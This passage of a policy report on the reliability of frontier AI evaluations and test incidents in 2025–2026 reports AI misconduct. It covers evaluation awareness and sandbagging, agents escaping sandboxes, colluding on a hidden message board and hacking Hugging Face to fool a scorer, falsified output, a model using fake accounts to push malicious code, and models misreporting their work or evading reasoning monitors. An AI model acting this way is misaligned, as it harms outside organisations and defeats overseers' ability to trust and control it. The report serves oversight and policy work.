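The intermediate results were slightly more favourable to the models. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit.

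The trial is good evidence that a chatbot in mid-2025 did not have a very large effect, such as turning most novices into competent virologists within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence against a small or moderate effect, which could still be important if many people tried. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

It also used models that are now more than a year old, the same drawback that Anthropic found in slow laboratory studies. A better model might give more accurate advice, and users might have learned to ask better questions. Nobody can estimate the effect of these changes from the 2025 figures.

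A similar gap between tests and practice appears in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The completion rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

Naam uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. He estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long.

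Part of that difference comes from how people measure task length. METR times contractors who are new to the project, while the companies' figures are for work that their own experts know well. Naam accepts that an expert could be as much as ten times faster. If so, the remaining gap would be a factor of three or four. That is much smaller than the headline figure but still considerable, and METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

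A poor harness makes a model look weaker than it is, while tidy tasks and undefended networks make it look more useful than it would be in practice. Evaluators can't assume these errors cancel out, because their sizes are unknown and differ from one risk to another.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently than it does in ordinary use. The problems described so far would exist even without this. Evaluation awareness matters most in propensity tests, where a model can appear harmless just by behaving well during the test. In a capability test, a model could also underperform on purpose, or "sandbag".

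Researchers measure awareness in three main ways:

- They search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test, and report the share of cases that contain one.
- They show the model transcripts and ask whether each comes from a test or from real use, which measures whether it can tell the difference.
- They look inside the model for patterns of activity associated with recognising a test.

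The first method is the most common and probably the least complete, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a case in which the first two methods gave different results. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but both models could tell tests from real use when asked directly.

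The rise in such remarks from 2% to 20.6% during OpenAI's training of o3 was measured in a single experimental run, and only in what the model wrote. More recent models still show such awareness. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card as reporting more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, which makes the usual measurement less trustworthy.

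A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't prove that this awareness changed its behaviour, so researchers have to vary the awareness and measure the effect. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a large set of tests. But covert actions became more common when the researchers altered the model's reasoning to make it less aware of being tested, and rarer when they made it more aware. They therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

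Anthropic tried a more direct method before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It identified patterns in the model's internal activity linked to recognising a test and suppressed them while the model ran. Misbehaviour increased moderately in some tests. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though suppressing internal activity can also disrupt a model in other ways.

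In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues tested suppression on a model whose behavior in real use was already known. They had trained it to use a certain programming style only when it thought it was in a test. Suppressing the relevant patterns made it behave as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained clues that it was in a test. The method therefore works in at least one case, but the habit was artificial and harmless, and a frontier model's awareness of being tested might be harder to locate.

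A clean evaluation result is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise tests and behaves better in them. Consider a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10% of real situations of a certain kind. If it never recognised a test, it would have about a 0.5% chance of behaving well in all of 50 independent tests, so a clean result would be strong evidence that a model does not misbehave this often. If it recognised 80% of tests and always behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of all tests, and the chance of a clean result would be 36%.

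Running more tests helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them as tests. If it recognised every one, it would pass them all, however many there were. Instead of adding more obvious tests, evaluators can learn more by trying to make tests more realistic, suppress the model's awareness of being tested, or compare the results with records of its actual use.

METR saw overt misbehaviour in GPT-5.6 Sol, such as cheating and concealment. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these problems, because this suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. METR might worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since that model could have learned to evade detection.

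This argument would be hard to refute if both good and bad behaviour counted as grounds for concern. It becomes useful when evaluators can distinguish between the two explanations for good behaviour. A developer would have a good case that its model had improved if it changed the training to remove the cause of the cheating, and then found less cheating in realistic tests and internal use. It would not have a good case if it only penalised the model whenever a monitor caught it. METR thinks that checking this requires deep access to internal systems, which traditional pre-deployment tests don't give evaluators.

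### Whether evaluators agree with one another

If two teams independently test the same model and get the same result, that result is less likely to be due to one team's mistake. To find out how well their methods match, government institutes ran joint exercises through their international network in November 2024 and February 2025, followed by a third on AI agents.

In the second exercise, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. An AI judge and human reviewers marked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and that the reliability of the judges varied too. An apparent weakness in a model's safeguards in Telugu, for example, could therefore be partly due to the AI judge's errors in marking Telugu answers.

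The third exercise involved eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and the UK led tests of hacking. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the participants mainly wanted to understand methodological problems, not to rank models. The exercises help identify sources of disagreement, but they were not designed to measure, and do not show, how often two institutes would reach different verdicts on the same unreleased model.

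In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests would work.

An OpenAI result shows how a ranking can depend on the scoring rule. In a test of how often models invent facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more but also made more mistakes. For example, a cautious model might answer 30 out of 100 questions and get 25 right, while a bold one answers 90 and gets 50 right. The bold model would have twice as many correct answers but eight times as many wrong ones, so which model did better would depend on how much harm a wrong answer does.

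Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Anthropic probably did not rig its tests, since it reported good results for a competitor's model. But the two companies used different tests, and each knew its own models much better than the other's. When their reports give different impressions of a model, readers can't tell whether the tests, the setup or the interpretation is responsible.

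A more informative exercise would have two evaluators test the same version of a model twice. They would use the same harness and scoring rule in the first round, and their own preferred methods in the second. Disagreement in the first round would point to chance or errors in running the test, and any additional disagreement in the second would come from the evaluators' choices. This would be expensive with frontier models and hard to fit into the few days that many evaluators get.

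### How developers allow for the errors

Developers know about most of these problems and try to allow for them in their policies, with safety margins and with stronger safeguards when a result is unclear. They also combine several kinds of evidence so that no decision depends on one score.

Safety margins work well against sampling error because developers can estimate its size statistically. A developer could treat 3 successes in 10 as a 60% success rate, the top of the interval. But this doesn't work for every source of uncertainty. If METR had used the top of its widest interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have credited the model with the ability to do tasks that take a person five years, which nobody believed. In such cases, evaluators have to use other evidence to decide which values are plausible.

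Margins are less dependable against poor elicitation. A developer that added a generous margin of ten percentage points to Astra's standard ARC-AGI-3 score would still have underestimated its score with the adapter by 27 points. Running the strongest available harness would have been more useful than debating the size of the margin. A margin on a misbehaviour rate would also help little if the model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

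Several lines of evidence are more reliable than one if they fail for different reasons. Three tests that each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time would all miss it only 2.7% of the time if their errors were independent. If all three used the same inadequate harness, they might all miss it nearly 30% of the time. Developers often report how many tests a model passed, but they would make a stronger case by explaining why one mistake couldn't have affected every test. A biology benchmark, a laboratory trial and records of how people use a released model differ enough to give some protection against a shared mistake. Usage records are available only after release, so a developer deciding whether to launch a new model has to rely on records from an older one.

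## Cases from 2025 and 2026 in which evaluations shaped or disrupted development

Several models gave ambiguous test results in 2025 and 2026. Only such results show how cautious a developer is in practice, even if its policy requires it to allow for errors in its tests. In some other cases from those years, the tests themselves harmed people outside the company.

### Models that tests could not clear

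In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Its evaluations hadn't established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic could no longer rule this out.

Anthropic had outlined these safeguards in October 2024. The plan included vetting users who needed looser restrictions, classifiers that screen questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and quick fixes for newly found jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). It also called for tighter control over who could access the model's weights. Although Anthropic was being cautious about the model, it slightly lowered its security standard about a week before the release by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand.

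It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards. The randomised trial with novices that summer was too small to settle the question, and Anthropic did not yet have that result in May.

The decision reversed the burden of proof. If a developer adds safeguards only after a test has shown that a model is dangerous, an ambiguous result changes nothing. If it adds them unless tests have ruled the danger out, the same result is enough. Suppose unneeded safeguards cost C, a missed danger costs H, and the safeguards would prevent the harm. A developer that puts the probability of danger at p should add them when

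p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If missing a danger is 20 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. A test that leaves that probability at 30% is far from either showing danger or ruling it out.

This makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm. But once a developer can't clear any of its new models, the label "treated as dangerous" becomes less informative, because it covers both models that are almost certainly harmless and models that are almost certainly harmful.

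Anthropic handled doubt differently with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It decided, on partly subjective evidence and its own judgment, that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, although this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the main risks from a model that pursued the wrong goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic did similar work anyway in its published report on sabotage risk. It has since redefined the threshold, so readers can't easily compare Opus 4.6 with later models.

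### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra were ambiguous at first but eventually gave a firm result. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, as OpenAI wrote the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

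Without waiting for certainty, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

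By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical, 25 days after saying it couldn't rule this out.

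The definition requires success against "many" critical systems, or a new kind of attack carried out from start to finish. The examples OpenAI published don't clearly show either, so the designation probably also depended on expert judgment or unpublished results. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution.

The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, initially only to businesses, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). It reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

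That is a large improvement, but at an 8.5% failure rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would still succeed at least once about 83% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI supplements refusals with classifiers and stricter treatment of accounts it considers high-risk. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says OpenAI trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from these users.

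Astra's behaviour remained uncertain. OpenAI described it as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to respect restrictions and stay within its assigned task. But eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model was harder to monitor through its written reasoning, which makes its good test results harder to interpret. The public also had little time to examine OpenAI's case, because the company published the details only at launch, in the system card.

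### One restricted release and one cancelled release

Semafor compared Astra's limited rollout with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. UK AISI's attack simulation supported that decision, but it had no active defenders, so it was unclear how well Mythos Preview would do against a company that was watching for intruders.

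Anthropic chose to restrict the April release, but the US government also limited who could use its Mythos models. Export controls in June took the models off the market for a time, and on 3 September the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled a release for a different reason. On 28 September, it said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. It had planned to launch the model in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking.

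OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The persistence that makes an agent useful may also make it more willing to ignore limits, although OpenAI hasn't established that this happened here.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal didn't say which ones, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model was dangerous or just slightly worse than an unusually well-behaved predecessor. It might still have done better than older models that OpenAI had released.

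Restricting access would probably have helped less with this model than with Mythos Preview. A company can reduce the danger from a model that is good at hacking by choosing who can use it. But a model that exceeds its instructions may do so even for a trusted customer, though that customer might supervise it more closely.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented harm came from a test of dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit a piece of software to retrieve an answer. OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do, so it ran them without all the safeguards it uses for customers.

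Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI said the incident didn't affect its own customers' data. The main cause was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

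*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they thought the scorer might reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

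Tasks that were too hard seem to have contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before then, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Evaluators can't simply drop such tasks, since a test needs some that models fail. OpenAI's answer is to train models to report a broken or impossible task and then stop.

The incident also damaged the evidence that evaluators rely on. In more than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined, agents had deliberately produced false output. The investigators found these cases easy to spot and saw no sign that agents had altered the original records, but a more careful model might be harder to catch.

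OpenAI had more than one chance to step in, as its own timeline makes clear.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first unauthorised message for other agents |
| Late May | An agent gets internet access without permission; an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
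| 8 July | Agents have set up a new message board after OpenAI rebuilt the service |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it connects them with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's own account is similar. The people who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, so they fixed a security problem without realising that their agents had been cooperating for weeks.

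OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but it didn't use it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. It also says it used lessons from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. Because the incident helped to shape the monitors, the estimate is weak evidence that they would catch a different incident.

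### Other tests that reached real targets

Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Meta also disclosed that a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

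Testing by an independent body didn't prevent such harm. In early August, UK AISI disclosed unauthorised actions by agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The disclosure concerned 122 runs. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that the agents had attacked "real people and organizations". Stokel-Walker described the episode in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* as evidence of a growing control problem.

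In one case, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this was because Anthropic's training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested. The second explanation would be much less reassuring about their behaviour in ordinary use.

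*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes from its tests on the same day as UK AISI's announcement. One of the incidents revealed that day was a break-in at a real website.

Anthropic responded by suspending external cyber evaluations. It announced the suspension on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and said it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The suspension protected outsiders from another accident but reduced independent testing at a time when models were rapidly getting better at hacking. OpenAI took a less drastic approach with Astra, promising to recommend security controls to outside partners who run high-risk tests.

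### How much outsiders could verify

Most of what is known about these cases comes from the organisations whose models or tests caused the harm. The main exception is METR and Redwood's inquiry, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited it to the period from 7 to 13 July. The terms of the inquiry also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the planned fixes. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI and didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication.

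They could therefore explain what the agents did and why, but could not say whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. The warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems both fell outside the agreed dates. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong called these terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for access and editorial independence like that of the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator.

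The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR says a fuller inquiry would need to answer. These include whether agents tried to deceive people, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

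The public cases are also a small and unusual sample. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only a few of those incidents are known in any detail. OpenAI appears in most of the cases here partly because it published so much about them. A developer that never reviewed its old test logs would have nothing to disclose and might look safer.

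Decisions about releases have the opposite problem. A company that holds back a model can present this as proof of responsibility, and warning that the model is too powerful to release freely also advertises it. If a developer released a model despite a worrying result, outsiders would probably never hear of it. These cases show that evaluations can stop a release, but not how often a release went ahead when an evaluation should have stopped it.

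### Why a check before release comes too late

OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule requiring evaluation before release would not have applied to it. The first unauthorised message appeared during training, 60 days before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

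In June, METR's pre-deployment testing found a similar tendency in a related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often. That model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the July incident. The test was a useful warning about the kind of behaviour to expect, but it didn't cover the internal model that did most of the damage.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that agents escaped and reached outside systems before anyone independent had properly examined the controls meant to contain them. Some of those controls are used to contain agents during testing. Before running a hacking test, a developer needs to know whether the model can break out of the test environment, but a hacking test is one of the main ways to find out. The developer can start with a weaker or partly trained version in a more isolated environment, and move on to harder tests only if the isolation holds.

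Earlier testing isn't enough if nobody acts on the results. An OpenAI team had seen some of the warning signs in late May, well before any release decision, but the company needed a clear rule about who had to be told about them and who could stop the runs.

### Paused training and wider monitoring

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned frontier run on hold until 28 August, by which time it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It was still holding back some smaller experiments in September.

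OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools at all. Detectors look for suspicious patterns inside the model and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false.

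The monitoring requires a lot of computation, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. eWeek described this as a fifth of a computing cluster, but OpenAI's estimate is relative only to the computation used for the monitored work.

OpenAI also tested Astra for the behaviour that had caused the July incident. In simulations based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Both models ran without their normal safeguards, so the difference probably reflects their training. But OpenAI had designed the test around a known incident and had focused on the same kind of behaviour when training Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

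The new controls soon failed in another way. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training.

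OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out routes that take more skill to exploit, or that the monitors would detect only after an agent had reached the internet. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a separate pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

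### The US government's practices for test incidents

On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's testing centre, CAISSI, wrote them with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The practices draw on existing guidance for computer-security incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models. The document uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order required agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

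The central term is "control incident", which means that an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The source of the problem is the AI system itself, rather than someone attacking a computer system as in an ordinary security incident. There is also a category for near-misses, which might include a case reported in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control': Stuart Russell's warning about AI agents rings true*. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them.

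The definition excludes actions that an agent takes on an attacker's instructions, for instance through text planted on a web page. This exclusion works when the attacker is a person, but it is harder to apply to the Hugging Face incident, in which one agent had doubts about an unauthorised action but went ahead after another agent wrote "GO". That instruction did not come from the first agent's operator or a human attacker. Investigators would have to look at the whole group of agents to see that no person had asked for the attack.

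The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to the National Law Review. Several match OpenAI's failures in July closely:

- Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and give them only the access they need.
- They should monitor the model, its harness and the network, and make sure that agents can't interfere with the monitors.
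- Before restarting, they should check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- They should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if those systems weren't its final target.

If OpenAI had followed the advice on restarting in early July, it might have discovered that agents could still communicate after the rebuild. But its responders would first have had to recognise that this was a control incident, and they thought it was an ordinary security problem.

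Another recommended practice is to avoid making future misbehaviour harder to detect when correcting a model after an incident in training. Penalising only what a monitor catches could have that effect.

The practices also introduce a structured risk assessment that developers should carry out before they start a training run or an evaluation. Developers should begin or resume only when their leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs. This would have applied to OpenAI's internal model in May, months before any public launch could have triggered a test and even though no launch was planned. The company's leaders would still have decided whether the risk was acceptable, and they could have skipped the assessment because the practices are voluntary.

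## Efforts to set standards for evaluations and evaluators

The incident practices that US agencies published in October leave the final decision to a developer's leaders. In older fields, outsiders make part of that decision or at least check it. Financial audit is probably the closest comparison for AI evaluation. Auditors inspect confidential records on behalf of people who can't see them, and the company they inspect pays them.

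### Financial audit as a measure

Judged by financial audit, a mature testing field has five features:

- Agreed methods. Auditors follow published standards, so two firms that audit the same accounts look for broadly the same evidence.
- Repeatable results. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) goes back over parts of selected audits to see whether the evidence supported the conclusion.
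- Qualified, independent testers. Auditors need a licence, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.
- Reporting rules. An audit opinion has a standard form, and an auditor who couldn't get enough evidence has to say so.
- A duty to test again. A public company needs a new audit every year, even if it thinks nothing has changed.

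Standards for AI evaluations and evaluators are fragmentary. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections. Researchers who probe a model can lose access or face legal threats, so some want a legal safe harbour. Scores can change with the harness or the marking rule. Developers mostly decide for themselves when a changed model needs another test.

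Financial audit also shows that all five features together aren't enough, since Enron and Wirecard both had auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* presents these failures as a warning about audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. It also describes an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. A system card that names a respected evaluator could mislead readers in the same way.

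### Assurance levels and results that expire

*Frontier AI Auditing* came out in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The paper found that outside evaluators typically work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. Readers of a system card therefore can't tell whether the evaluator was free to publish bad results, or who chose the tests.

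The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier, although higher assurance usually requires deeper access.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Test one system through an interface and read some internal documents | Deliberate concealment; abilities that need sophisticated elicitation | $300,000–600,000 |
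| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff, read records of decisions | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitor continuously, with authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify hardware and records on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Unknown ways of evading checks; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

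The paper acknowledges that the costs are very uncertain. It describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, while the top two levels aren't yet feasible. It predicted that AAL-2 would become achievable by mid-2026. METR's review of Anthropic's internal monitoring lasted three weeks, much less than the months AAL-2 calls for.

Labels like these would make audit claims easier to compare. A finding of no dangerous hacking ability should be trusted more if the auditors repeated the company's tests than if they spent three weeks with an interface. But a level only describes the auditors' access and effort, which don't guarantee that the tests work. Auditors with years of full access could still reach a wrong conclusion about a model that recognises their tests and behaves well in them.

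The paper also recommends that auditors examine the whole company, because a good result for the best-known model can hide a riskier model elsewhere in the company. One example is the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Under the proposal for retesting, a result would expire when its assumptions stopped being true. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the model. If a condition changed materially, the certificate would drop to a lower level or lapse until auditors had reviewed the change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and serious incidents when they happen, and use automated monitoring to check the live system.

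Under this scheme, the April update in the earlier example would put the January result in doubt as soon as the developer added the new tools, even if nobody had shown that the model had become more dangerous. A material change is hard to define, however. Accounting errors can be measured in dollars, but there is no consensus on how much a model's capability has to change before auditors must look again. If every new system prompt counted, certificates would lapse very quickly. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, from a group that promotes independent verification, adds that the same input can produce different outputs by chance, so a single test can't verify even an unchanged model.

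Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that would gain work from wider auditing. The Decoder reported that AVERI has raised $7.5 million, some of it from the AI Underwriting Company and from employees of leading AI companies. These ties are a reason to want a second opinion on the costs and the timetable. They matter less for the finding about contracts, because developers could easily refute it by publishing theirs if it were wrong.

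### AEF-1 and the terms of an evaluation

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, released its first standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. It sets "minimum operating conditions" for third-party evaluations, covering independence, access and transparency. It leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to others.

Independence requires that an evaluator's payment not depend on the results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) would exclude from the work anyone who directly holds shares in the company under evaluation, or whose immediate family does. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar only lead auditors from holding such shares and have everyone else disclose theirs, because so many experts own them that excluding them all might leave too few auditors.

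Neither rule addresses evaluators' hope of being invited back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotating evaluators, which would make the next invitation less valuable and keep teams from getting too comfortable with one developer.

The evaluator and the developer should have a clear agreement on access that sets out the evaluator's rights, its obligations and what it may do with the information it receives. This wouldn't guarantee deep access, but it would prevent some disputes during a one-week test. Transparency matters most to outsiders, who benefit from the other conditions only if someone reports whether the evaluator and the developer met them.

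AEF-1 doesn't seem to have a public list of adopters. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from Transluce, METR, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI, so the standard has support among evaluators. The invitation names no developers, who matter more for adoption because they control access.

### Work at the official standards bodies

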